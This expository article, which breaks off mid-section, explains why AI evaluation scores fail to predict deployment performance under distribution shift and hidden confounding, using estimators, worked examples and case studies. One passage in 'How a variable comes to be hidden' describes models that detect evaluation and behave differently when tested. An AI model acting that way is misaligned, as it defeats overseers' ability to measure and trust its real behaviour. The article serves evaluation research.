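# Generalising AI evaluation results to deployment under distribution shift with hidden confounding

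## What an evaluation score says about deployment

An AI evaluation runs a system on test cases, scores each response and averages the scores. Developers publish these averages when they release a model, and buyers and regulators read them as a forecast of how the system will perform in use. But people use the system on cases that differ from the test cases, a difference statisticians call distribution shift. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, current evaluations often fail to anticipate real-world performance. Evaluators can correct a score for differences they can see, but hidden confounding is a harder problem, because the test cases and the cases in use differ in something that nobody recorded and that affects both the inputs and the results.

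### Risk on the test, risk in use

Write $X$ for what the evaluator observes about a case, such as the prompt and any known facts about the user. Write $Y$ for the outcome against which the evaluator scores the response: a correct answer, say, or a human rating. A loss $\ell$ is a number for how badly the system did on one case, in the simplest version 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The risk of a fixed system $f$ is its expected loss on a distribution of cases:

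$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the failure rate. Test cases come from the evaluation distribution $P$, and cases in deployment come from the deployment distribution $Q$. A benchmark average $\hat R$ estimates $R_P(f)$, but the person deciding whether to rely on the system needs to know $R_Q(f)$, the risk of the same system $f$ under $Q$.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a benchmark score depends on one visible property of the questions, their difficulty. It describes a model by a curve that gives its success rate at each level of difficulty. The benchmark score is the average of that curve over the difficulties of the questions, so a different mix of questions can give the same model a different score. Two models can tie on a mostly easy benchmark and differ clearly on a harder one.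 In 10 of 25 popular benchmarks, question difficulties would need to move by at least a tenth of the full range, on average, to be spread evenly. An even spread is a neutral default rather than a measured pattern of use, so the count doesn't show how far any of those benchmarks is from a real deployment.

The error in using a test score as a deployment forecast splits into two parts:

$$\hat R - R_Q(f) = \underbrace{\hat R - R_P(f)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{R_P(f) - R_Q(f)}_{\text{shift error}}$$

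*Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann, 2022) also splits the error of statistical estimates in general into sampling error and shift error. Sampling error comes from testing finitely many cases and typically shrinks with the square root of their number, while shift error doesn't depend on the number of cases.

Suppose a system fails on 10% of cases under the evaluation distribution $P$ and 15% under the deployment distribution $Q$. With 100 test cases, a 95% confidence interval around a measured 10% runs from about 4% to 16%, which includes the deployment rate. With 10,000 cases, the interval narrows to between 9.4% and 10.6%, and the deployment rate falls well outside it. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng called this the Big Data Paradox in 2018: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated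 AI Evaluation* (2026) recreates it by making responses that participants had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the others. When evaluators labelled 5% of responses, the correlation between being labelled and the outcome was only 0.029, yet the resulting bias matched that of a typical online opt-in survey panel.

Standard error bars cover only sampling uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends treating benchmark questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" and reporting a standard error with every score. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across a broader universe of similar questions, and finds wider intervals for the latter. Both improve on a bare average, but the "similar questions" are still drawn from $P$, the benchmark's distribution. In *The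 s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) point out more generally that p-values and confidence intervals quantify uncertainty from sampling, while distributions also change between places and over time.

Safety testing has the same two-part structure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists a large enough sample and a representative one as separate conditions. If 458 prompts produce no harmful responses, the odds favouring a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% rise about tenfold. But that is the rate on the test prompts, and however many are tested, real users might trigger harm at a different rate if the prompts aren't representative.

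### External validity

Researchers call a finding externally valid when it carries over to people and settings beyond the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes the usual definition from a 2002 textbook by Shadish and colleagues, in which external validity is whether a causal relationship holds across different persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. Internal validity is the narrower property of being right about the setting studied.

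Whether a problem makes a score wrong or only limits how well it generalises depends on what the evaluator claims to measure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses the example of a token limit, a cap on how much text an agent may process. If the benchmark is supposed to measure what an agent can do, a limit that cuts capable agents short makes the score wrong. If the benchmark explicitly measures one model with one budget, the score may be correct but may not hold for a customer who runs the agent with a different budget. So the "fixed system" in the definition of risk has to include the surrounding software and the budget as well as the model.

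The deployment distribution is also somewhat idealised. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that in open-ended conversation, the next input depends on the user's choices, the interface and the system's own previous answers. We therefore can't determine what future users will type from logs of past conversations. A single $Q$ suits a bounded workflow better than a general-purpose chatbot.

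### Covariate, label and conditional shift

The joint probability of an input $X$ and its outcome $Y$ factors as $P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$ or as $P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$. Kinds of shift are named according to which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the outcome for a given input stays the same. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a healthcare chatbot whose users are mostly older women but whose raters are crowdworkers, who tend to be younger and more educated than the general population. If crowdworkers and users with the same recorded traits rate the same response alike, only the mix of raters is wrong, and importance weighting can correct the average rating by counting under-represented raters more heavily.

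In label shift, the frequency of outcomes changes, but each outcome still produces the same kinds of input. For example, 5% of a symptom checker's patients might have flu in summer and 30% in winter. If 80% of people with flu and 10% of people without it have a fever all year round, then by Bayes' rule a fever indicates flu in about 30% of summer cases and 77% of winter cases. Because the fever rates in the two groups stay the same, a statistician can use them to recalculate how likely a patient with a fever is to have flu when the frequency of flu changes.

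Conditional shift, which many papers call concept shift, is any change in the outcome given the input. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) mentions US food stamps, for which each state has its own eligibility rules. Households with the same recorded attributes may therefore receive food stamps in one state but not in another. The changed flu rate in the fever example also causes conditional shift.

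### Causal graphs and the hidden confounder

To see why these shifts often arrive together, it helps to write down how the data come about. A structural causal model has one equation per variable, which describes how that variable arises from its causes and some random noise:

$$X = g(U, N_X), \qquad Y = h(X, U, N_Y)$$

A causal graph represents the equations with an arrow from each cause to its effect, here $U \to X$, $U \to Y$ and $X \to Y$. The variable $U$ has arrows to both $X$ and $Y$, so it is their common cause. When $U$ is unobserved, the usual convention is to leave it out and add a two-headed arrow, $X \leftrightarrow Y$.

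A hidden confounder is an unobserved variable that affects both the observed inputs and the outcome. In a confounding shift, its distribution changes between evaluation and deployment while the equations relating the variables stay the same. Reddy and colleagues compare three graphs in which the distribution of an unobserved variable $U$ changes, and the position of the arrows determines what else changes.

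| Graph | What can change when $U$ shifts | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| $U \to X \to Y$ | $P(X)$, $P(Y)$, $P(X\mid Y)$ | $P(Y\mid X)$ |
| $U \to Y \to X$ | $P(X)$, $P(Y)$, $P(Y\mid X)$ | $P(X\mid Y)$ |
| $U \to X$ and $U \to Y$ | all four | nothing that involves only $X$ and $Y$ |

In $U \to X \to Y$, the hidden variable reaches the outcome only through the input. Anyone who knows $X$ learns nothing more about $Y$ from $U$, so $P(Y\mid X)$ survives, which is covariate shift. In $U \to Y \to X$ the same reasoning protects $P(X\mid Y)$, which gives label shift. When $U$ acts on both directly, neither protection holds. What the evaluator sees for a given input is an average over the hidden groups:

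$$P(Y\mid X=x) = \sum_u P(Y\mid X=x, U=u)\,P(U=u\mid X=x)$$

The distribution of outcomes within each hidden group, $P(Y\mid X=x, U=u)$, hasn't changed. But $P(Y\mid X=x)$ averages over the groups with weights $P(U=u\mid X=x)$, which are proportional to $P(X=x\mid U=u)\,P(U=u)$. If the groups' shares change, this average usually changes too. $P(X,Y\mid U)$ is still invariant, but nobody can check it or use it directly without observing $U$.

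Conditional shift can therefore arise in two ways. A legislature can rewrite the eligibility rules, which changes the equation for $Y$, or the distribution of the hidden variable $U$ can change while every equation stays the same. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) models distribution shift in the second way, with the shift in $U$ causing the conditional shift.

Reddy and colleagues measured these shifts in eight tabular datasets, found that all four factors changed in every one, and took this as a sign of hidden confounding. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a new rule that coincides with a new mix of inputs can also change all four factors at once. The estimates are puzzlingly large as well. For seven of the datasets, the mutual information that measures conditional shift is between 1.88 and 2.13, but a yes-or-no outcome such as food-stamp receipt can carry at most one bit.

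### How a variable comes to be hidden

Often a confounder is hidden because the evaluator never recorded it. A benchmark prompt rarely comes with the profession, health or purpose of the person who would have typed it, and these can affect both how someone words a request and whether the answer serves them. Mukundan and colleagues describe the same gap in hiring, where an applicant can be well represented on the recorded features and still differ materially in unrecorded circumstances. Guerdan and colleagues explicitly assume, for their correction, that the recorded traits of raters and content are rich enough to describe ratings in both populations.

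A variable can also be present in the raw data but lost during the analysis. Statistical corrections rarely use the full text. Guerdan and colleagues reduce each prompt and response to an embedding, a short list of numbers that summarises the text. If the wording hints at the user's expertise and the embedding drops that hint, the correction can't account for expertise. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) describes this loss of information as one of two sources of error for models that rely on such representations. Evaluators who kept the original text can go back to it for the missing information.

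The test setting can create a hidden variable of its own. Some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour to match, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a news-agency page about the report's release. The setting affects the input, perhaps through tidy instructions or placeholder names, and it affects the model's behaviour through what the model infers from those details. These cues are in the text the model receives, but they count as hidden because the evaluator doesn't know which details act as cues and so doesn't record them as variables.

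A model's belief about whether it is being tested is an especially difficult confounder because it may hardly vary within the evaluation. If the model treats every test case as a test and no real case as one, the evaluation contains no examples of how it behaves when it believes a case is real. Statisticians call this a failure of overlap, the condition that every kind of case in deployment has some chance of appearing in the evaluation. More tests of the same kind may add little. Kaur argues that if a single strategy governs the model's behaviour whenever it infers a test, all the tests together can't provide more evidence than knowing that strategy would.

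### What the data can and cannot settle

A quantity is identified when the data and the stated assumptions fix it to one value, and partially identified when they only narrow it to a set of values. Mukundan and colleagues use epidemic case counts as an example. Suppose a health service records 1,000 cases. If it knows it detects half of all infections, there were 2,000 infections, and the number is identified. If it knows only that it detects between 10% and 50%, there were between 2,000 and 10,000. Narrowing that range requires better knowledge of the detection rate rather than a more careful count of cases.

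Test data can leave the risk in deployment undetermined. If experts and novices send a system prompts that look alike, and nobody records who sent which, the test data may be the same whether the system fails both groups equally often or mostly fails novices. In a deployment with more novices than the test had, the system would fail more often in the second case.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, connects this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle in which every emerald seen so far fits two incompatible generalisations about the next one. Good results on legal questions that come with the relevant text fit the labels "general legal reasoning" and "answering questions about supplied text" equally well. The labels imply different performance only when a client's request requires finding current law, so more test questions written to the old template may never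 show which label is correct.

Partial identification can still be enough for a decision. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the proposed action is justified for every value in the possible range. If a clinic would accept any failure rate below 20%, it doesn't need an exact figure once it knows the rate is between 8% and 17%.

### Training a robust model and evaluating a fixed one

Much of the research on distribution shift aims to train better models. Its baseline is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ordinary training that pools the available data and picks the model with the lowest average loss. Hidden confounding can lead ERM badly astray. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the outcome rises with the input inside every environment, meaning every separate source of data, yet a regression on the pooled data learns that it falls. Robust training methods look for a model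 that does well across a range of distributions, for example by solving

$$\min_f \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} R_Q(f)$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is a set of distributions that the system might plausibly meet.

The main concern here is evaluation, where the system already exists and is often controlled by a company that won't retrain it on request. The evaluator therefore doesn't minimise over $f$ and only has to estimate or bound $R_Q(f)$. An evaluation succeeds if it reports the model's performance accurately, even when that performance is terrible, whereas a robust training method succeeds if the new model fails less often, even if nobody can measure its failure rate in use.

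For a fixed system the deployment risk depends on two things, the mix of inputs in deployment and the expected loss on each kind of input there:

$$R_Q(f) = \sum_x Q(X=x)\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)\mid X=x]$$

Usage logs can supply the mix of inputs in deployment without any scored responses. Estimating the expected losses on those inputs requires either scored cases from deployment or an assumption that the losses match those in the test. A hidden confounder can make that assumption false without leaving any trace in the test data.

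## Why correcting for visible differences is not enough

Suppose usage logs show that real users send a larger share of long queries than the test contained, and that the system fails more often on long queries. Giving the long test cases more weight corrects for this only if long queries are as hard in deployment as in the test. A hidden confounder can make them harder in deployment.

### Estimating deployment risk from test cases

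Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each test case by a ratio, the frequency of its inputs in deployment divided by their frequency in the test:

$$\hat R_{IW} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)\,\ell_i, \qquad w(x) = \frac{Q(X=x)}{P(X=x)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test cases and $\ell_i$ is the loss on case $i$. If a kind of query makes up 10% of the test and 20% of deployment, each test case of that kind counts double.

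*Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) gives the two assumptions behind reweighting test results. The first is that the shift is purely a covariate shift. The second is overlap, which is needed because the weight divides by $P(X=x)$, so a kind of case that never appears in the test has no usable weight.

When the inputs are rich, the evaluator has to estimate the weights. Morrison and colleagues do this with a model that predicts whether a case came from the evaluation data or the deployment data, and they turn its odds into weights. An evaluator can also skip the weights, fit a model $\hat h(x)$ that predicts the loss from the inputs, and average its predictions over the deployment inputs. Either approach goes wrong if its model is wrong. The doubly robust estimator combines them:

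$$\hat R_{DR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat h(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat w(X_i)\,\big[\ell_i - \hat h(X_i)\big]$$

The first term averages the predicted loss over $m$ deployment inputs $\tilde X_j$. The second term is the weighted average difference between the actual and predicted losses in the test. With enough data, the estimate is correct if at least one of the two models, $\hat h$ or the model for the weights, is correct. If $\hat h$ is correct, the differences average out to zero even if the weights are wrong, and if the weights are correct, the second term cancels the error in $\hat h$. The remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, which is why evaluators can use flexible machine-learning models for both. The correction that Guerdan and colleagues proposed for unrepresentative raters is an estimator of this kind.

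The word "doubly" refers only to the two models, and both still require the outcome to behave the same way, given $X$, in the test and in deployment. Morrison and colleagues call a variable associated with the size of the error a "prediction error modifier". A hidden confounder can be a prediction error modifier that is missing from the inputs of both models.

### A constructed example

This example uses invented numbers, which later sections reuse to compare methods. A company tests a customer-support assistant. The evaluator records only query length, $X$, which is either short or long. The hidden variable $U$ equals 1 if the user left out a key fact, such as which version of the product they own. Users who don't know which fact matters tend to describe everything else at length, so 60% of their queries are long, against 20% for other users. The assistant also fails far more often when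 the fact is missing. In this example, nothing else in the text reveals the omission.

People who know the product wrote most of the test queries, and only 10% of those queries lack the key fact. In deployment A, ordinary customers use the assistant, and 50% of their queries lack the key fact. The last column describes deployment B, discussed below.

| Query | Key fact | Failure rate | Share of test | Share of deployment A | Share of deployment B |
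|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Present ($U=0$) | 5% | 72% | 40% | 54% |
| Short | Missing ($U=1$) | 40% | 4% | 20% | 6% |
| Long | Present ($U=0$) | 10% | 18% | 10% | 36% |
| Long | Missing ($U=1$) | 60% | 6% | 30% | 4% |

In a test of 10,000 queries, we'd expect 7,600 short ones with 520 failures and 2,400 long ones with 540 failures. The measured failure rates are therefore 6.8% on short queries, 22.5% on long ones and 10.6% overall.

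The logs from deployment A show that 40% of queries are long, against 24% in the test. Importance weighting gives each long test query a weight of $0.40/0.24 \approx 1.67$ and each short one a weight of $0.60/0.76 \approx 0.79$. The predicted failure rate is

$$0.60 \times 6.8\% + 0.40 \times 22.5\% = 13.1\%$$

The failure rates and shares in the table give a true failure rate of 29.0% in deployment A. Reweighting closes only 2.5 of the 18.4 percentage points between the test score and the true rate. The doubly robust estimator also gives 13.1%. With only two kinds of input, the evaluator can estimate both the weights and the average losses almost perfectly, so there is no modelling error for this estimator to correct.

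### Where the missing error comes from

The derivation assumes that the expected loss for a given $x$ and $u$ is the same in the test and in deployment, so the assistant is neither better nor worse at any particular kind of query. Write $L(x,u)$ for that expected loss. The true deployment risk averages it over the hidden groups as they occur in deployment:

$$R_Q(f) = \sum_x Q(x)\sum_u L(x,u)\,Q(u\mid x)$$

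Reweighting fixes the first factor, $Q(x)$. But it takes the average loss at each $x$ from the test, where the hidden groups have their test proportions:

$$R_{IW} = \sum_x Q(x)\sum_u L(x,u)\,P(u\mid x)$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the bias. When $U$ is 0 or 1, it simplifies to

$$R_Q(f) - R_{IW} = \sum_x Q(x)\,\big[L(x,1)-L(x,0)\big]\,\big[Q(U{=}1\mid x)-P(U{=}1\mid x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of lacking the fact on the failure rate among queries of the same length. The second is the change in the share of those queries that lack the fact. In deployment A, that share rises from 25% to 75% for long queries and from 5.3% to 33.3% for short ones. Long queries therefore add $0.40 \times 0.50 \times 0.50 = 10.0$ percentage points to the failure rate, and short ones add $0.60 \times 0.35 \times 0.281 = 5.9$, which together make up the 15.9 points that reweighting missed.

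The bias disappears if either bracket is zero for every $x$. It can also disappear by chance, if the errors for short and long queries cancel. An evaluator who can't observe $U$ can't calculate either bracket, but a sensitivity analysis can bound the bias by assuming a maximum size for each.

The same problem affects training. Some methods look for a relationship that stays stable across environments. Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, note that these methods usually assume the inputs include every factor that drives the outcome and might change.

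### Two deployments with the same logs

Deployment B has the same users as the test, and 10% of queries still lack the key fact. But the company has changed the interface, perhaps by adding a larger text box, so 40% of queries are now long, whether or not they lack the key fact. The true failure rate is 11.1%.

The logs from A and B look the same, with 60% short queries and 40% long ones, and the test data are also the same. So any method that uses only test results and unlabelled deployment inputs (those without scored outcomes) has to give the same answer for both. Because the true rates are 29.0% and 11.1%, that answer must be wrong by at least 9 percentage points for at least one of them. More test cases or longer logs wouldn't reduce this minimum error.

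Reweighting also predicts 13.1% for B, which is 2 points too high and further from the truth than the uncorrected test score of 10.6%. Correcting for the visible difference made the forecast worse because the extra long queries in B come from the interface. Most of them contain the key fact, so they are easier than the long queries in the test. For 13.1% to be exactly right, the mix of hidden groups among short queries and among long queries would have to stay as it was in the test. If it did, and the share of long queries rose to 40%, about 13.2% of all queries would lack the fact.

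### Impossibility results

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Suppose an evaluator knows the exact distribution of inputs and outcomes in testing, and the exact distribution of inputs in deployment. The evaluator can identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment only if the assumptions about the shift determine the distribution of outcomes given inputs there. In that sense, estimating a model's accuracy can be as hard as finding the best possible model. The requirement is slightly weaker for one particular system, because the evaluator needs only its average loss at each input, but Deployments A and B show that the data may not determine even that.

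No single method can therefore work for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which the same data fit both covariate shift and label shift, and the two imply different error rates. The same problem arises in the flu example from the previous section, with a rule that diagnoses flu whenever a patient has a fever. A clinic with summer records sees the share of patients with fever rise from 13.5% to 31%, but that rise alone can't show which kind of shift has occurred. If a patient with fever is no more likely to have flu than before, as covariate shift requires, the rule's error rate will be 22.6%. If flu has become more common and causes fever as often as it did before, as label shift requires, the error rate will be 13.0%.

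Earlier impossibility results concern learning a new predictor rather than scoring an existing one. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents two that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010. Each shows that learning can fail under covariate shift even with one further assumption. The first assumes that some single rule would do well on both populations, and the second that the two input distributions are close, by a measure suited to the rules under consideration. In both cases, for any learning algorithm and any amount of labelled training data and unlabelled target data, there are problems on which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of being wrong at least half the time.

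An example in the survey shows how this can happen. The training cases sit at the odd multiples of a tiny step along a line and are all labelled 0, while the target cases sit at the even multiples and are all labelled 1. The two sets interleave so finely that any threshold on the line splits both in almost the same proportions. Covariate shift technically holds, because the sets share no points and so no point has conflicting labels. But the best rule for the training data fails on nearly every target case. It fails because the sets don't overlap, not because of a hidden confounder, so evaluators need to check overlap even when they have good reason to rule out confounding.

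*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that no algorithm is robust to every shift and that the role of theory is to state, test and exploit assumptions about which shifts can occur. A forecast of deployment performance is therefore only as credible as its assumption about what stays the same.

### Correction when everything relevant is recorded

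Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how much an evaluator can correct if the assumptions hold. They deal with covariate shift and selective labels together. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. A hospital, for example, has a laboratory result only for patients whose doctor ordered the test. Ulichney and Coston suggest that language model evaluations have a similar problem, because users give feedback on only some responses.

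Let $D=1$ if the outcome for a test case is available, and let $\pi(x)$ be the probability of this for a case with inputs $x$. Then

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{Q(X)}{P(X)}\cdot\frac{D}{\pi(X)}\cdot\ell(f(X),Y)\right]$$

Suppose patients over 80 make up 10% of the original hospital's patients and 20% of the new hospital's, and doctors at the original hospital test half of the over-80s. Each tested patient over 80 then counts $2 \times 2 = 4$ times. Ulichney and Coston build a doubly robust estimator from this formula. It needs overlap, both between hospitals and between tested and untested patients. It also needs the outcome given $X$ to be the same at both hospitals, and doctors' decisions to test must not depend on anything related to the outcome but missing from $X$.

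They tested the new estimator on eICU, a database of over 200,000 admissions to intensive care in the United States. In one experiment they kept real patient characteristics but simulated the outcomes, so that they knew the correct answer. Older patients had a higher risk and were less likely to have a recorded outcome. At three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the original hospital, the estimator had less bias than methods that corrected only covariate shift or only selective labels, and less than a simple combination of weights. Its advantage in total error was smaller. A method that corrected only covariate shift did about as well at one hospital, as did one that corrected only selective labels at another. The simulation favours the estimator, because selection depended only on characteristics that the estimator used.

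With real laboratory outcomes, the estimators sometimes disagreed substantially. For a blood marker of heart strain, the new estimate at two of the hospitals was well above both the uncorrected error and the estimate corrected only for selective labels. Nobody knows which figure is right, because the outcomes of untested patients are unknown.

Ulichney and Coston also deliberately violated their own assumptions. When they added an unobserved variable that affected both the outcome and whether it was recorded, every estimator became more biased as the variable's influence grew. The same happened when they changed the distribution of the outcome given $X$. For small violations, the new estimator was still among the best, but the evaluator can't directly check from the data whether a violation is small. Doctors may well order tests because a patient looks ill in a way the database doesn't record.

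### Betting on regularities

Another approach is to rely on a pattern that held in past shifts. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. For several image datasets, including satellite photographs and pictures of wildlife, the points lay close to a line across model designs, training settings and amounts of training data. The correlation was weaker in other cases, such as on some artificially corrupted images and on tissue slides.

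*Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that anyone who knows the line can use it to predict a model's accuracy under the shift from its ordinary test score. But estimating the line's slope and intercept usually requires other models' scored results on the shifted data. If the company in the running example had scored several assistants in deployment A, it might have a useful line for a new assistant there. That line could still be badly wrong in deployment B, and the company couldn't tell from the logs.

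The correlation can also reverse. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports real datasets on which models that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. A developer who picks the model with the best test score will then miss the one that works best in use. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can cause this reversal.

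Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, tested text classifiers under a shift in confounding. They trained the models on data from two sources, such as two sets of clinical notes. The outcome was about four times as common in one source as in the other during training, and they reversed this ratio for testing. After the reversal, accuracy in the group where each model did worst was 0.83 for detecting drug abuse in notes, 0.51 for hate speech and 0.37 for predicting patient deaths with ordinary training. Across five training runs with different random seeds, the score before the shift didn't reliably predict the score after it. This is a narrower test than Miller and colleagues' comparison of many kinds of model, but it shows that models with similar scores before a confounding shift can differ considerably after it.

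Tan and colleagues could predict the scores well from the size of the shift, which explained 86% to 97% of the variation in the three main datasets. However, calculating this size requires knowing how common the outcome is in each source during deployment. They call the problem "mathematically intractable" if the confounder is entirely hidden and has no proxy.

Some methods try to predict a model's accuracy in deployment from its behaviour on unlabelled inputs. Garg and colleagues propose one that uses the model's confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of test cases below it equals the model's error rate on the test. It then uses the share of deployment cases below that threshold as its estimate of the error rate in deployment. In their experiments, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

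*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten such methods ranked models by accuracy, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. On one set of artificially corrupted images, the method from Garg and colleagues had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the true accuracies, where 1 is a perfect ranking. On chest X-rays of the patient group that models handled worst, its correlation was 0.05, and six of the ten methods had negative correlations. Yu and colleagues suspect that the models' overconfidence is the cause. In a dataset of faces, for example, most blond people in the training data are women, and models confidently classify blond men as not blond. When Yu and colleagues tested five methods on subgroups without such a misleading association, the methods worked much better.

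*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) also notes that confidence is misleading when models stay confident in wrong answers, and that measuring how far the inputs have shifted can't separate harmless shifts from harmful ones. It proposes comparing the model's internal computations across datasets, and reports better predictions on three image benchmarks. But if deployments A and B send the assistant the same mix of queries, its confidence and internal computations will have the same distribution in both. The inputs have also shifted equally far from the test, with long queries up from 24% to 40% in both deployments, but the failure rate is 29.0% in A and 11.1% in B.

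## Evidence that test results and results in use come apart

Deployments A and B are invented, but researchers have also scored real systems both on a test and under conditions closer to use, and the two scores often differ a lot. A gap alone doesn't show hidden confounding, because it can have other causes. The test questions may have appeared in the system's training data (contamination), the mix of visible inputs may have changed, the two studies may have defined success differently, or the scoring software may have had a bug. Reynolds argues that two results can be joined only if they match in system, population, conditions, outcome and period, or if separate evidence bridges the difference. The same checklist helps explain why two results disagree.

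### Medical advice to the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone feels ill at home and must decide what to do. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each. Participants chose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Some had help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

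When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

Part of this gap arises because the test scored the model's answer, while the user study scored the person's. But Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for conditions that the models mentioned, which allows a closer comparison. The models named a relevant condition 18 to 32 percentage points less often when a member of the public described the problem than when they were tested alone. GPT-4o's rate fell from 94.7% of cases to 65.7%, Llama 3's from 99.2% to 67.0%, and Command R+'s from 90.8% to 73.2%. Users then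 left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers.

Users' incomplete messages are a likely cause. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that in 16 the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The missing information is very similar to the missing key fact in the running example. Someone who doesn't know which symptoms matter writes a different message and is also less likely to get a useful answer. A company that sees only the message can't tell what the person left out.

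Contamination probably doesn't explain the models' high scores when tested alone, since the doctors wrote the scenarios for the study. A visible shift in inputs is harder to rule out. A complete case description looks very different from a patient's typical opening message, and Bean and colleagues didn't test whether correcting for visible features such as length would close the gap. The study therefore shows how hidden confounding can arise, but doesn't measure how much of the gap it explains.

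Two common substitutes for real users also failed to predict the results. On 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from the medical licensing benchmark MedQA, models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more than people did, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to those of real participants. They also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one.

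The study took place in 2024. Newer models would probably do better when tested on the scenarios without users, but Bean and colleagues say it's unclear whether real users would benefit.

### Code that passes its tests

In the medical study, the inputs and the outcome measure changed together. With code, researchers can change only the outcome measure, because two judges can score the same piece of work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this for SWE-bench Verified in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). In this benchmark, AI agents fix real issues in open-source software and an automated grader runs tests on each fix. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 AI-written patches from five models without telling them who had written each patch.

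The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the AI approval rates by 68% to allow for noisy judgments. A model with 34% approval, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment.

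The tasks and patches are identical in both measurements and only the loss function $\ell$ differs, so hidden confounding can't explain this gap. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, which the tests never covered. They rejected others because they broke other code or didn't fix the issue, so the tests had missed a bug. METR also notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompting might remove many of the style problems.

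A confounder could still affect how well these results apply elsewhere. Projects have unwritten standards that affect both the issues people file and the fixes maintainers accept. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn and 23.3 for Sphinx, but each figure has a standard error above 4 points, so the study can't show whether the gap really differs between the two projects. A company with stricter reviewers might see a larger gap.

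Automated graders can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests taken from a real project may reject valid solutions, because the tests were written to check one particular change. METR looked for this problem and found it in only one of the 27 issues it checked.

A bug in the scoring software can produce an equally large discrepancy. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, audited scores on τ-bench, a benchmark that scores an agent by the state it leaves a database in. The benchmark works out the correct state by resetting the database and applying its reference solution. Chen's software read the database after this step, so it gave agents credit for the reference solution. Scoring the same 4,320 runs correctly cut the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent came first. The benchmark's own software doesn't read the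 database a second time, so its scores don't have this error.

### A sepsis model in other hospitals

The best-known medical example is an older model that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes hospital record software, built the model, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually measure such models by their AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

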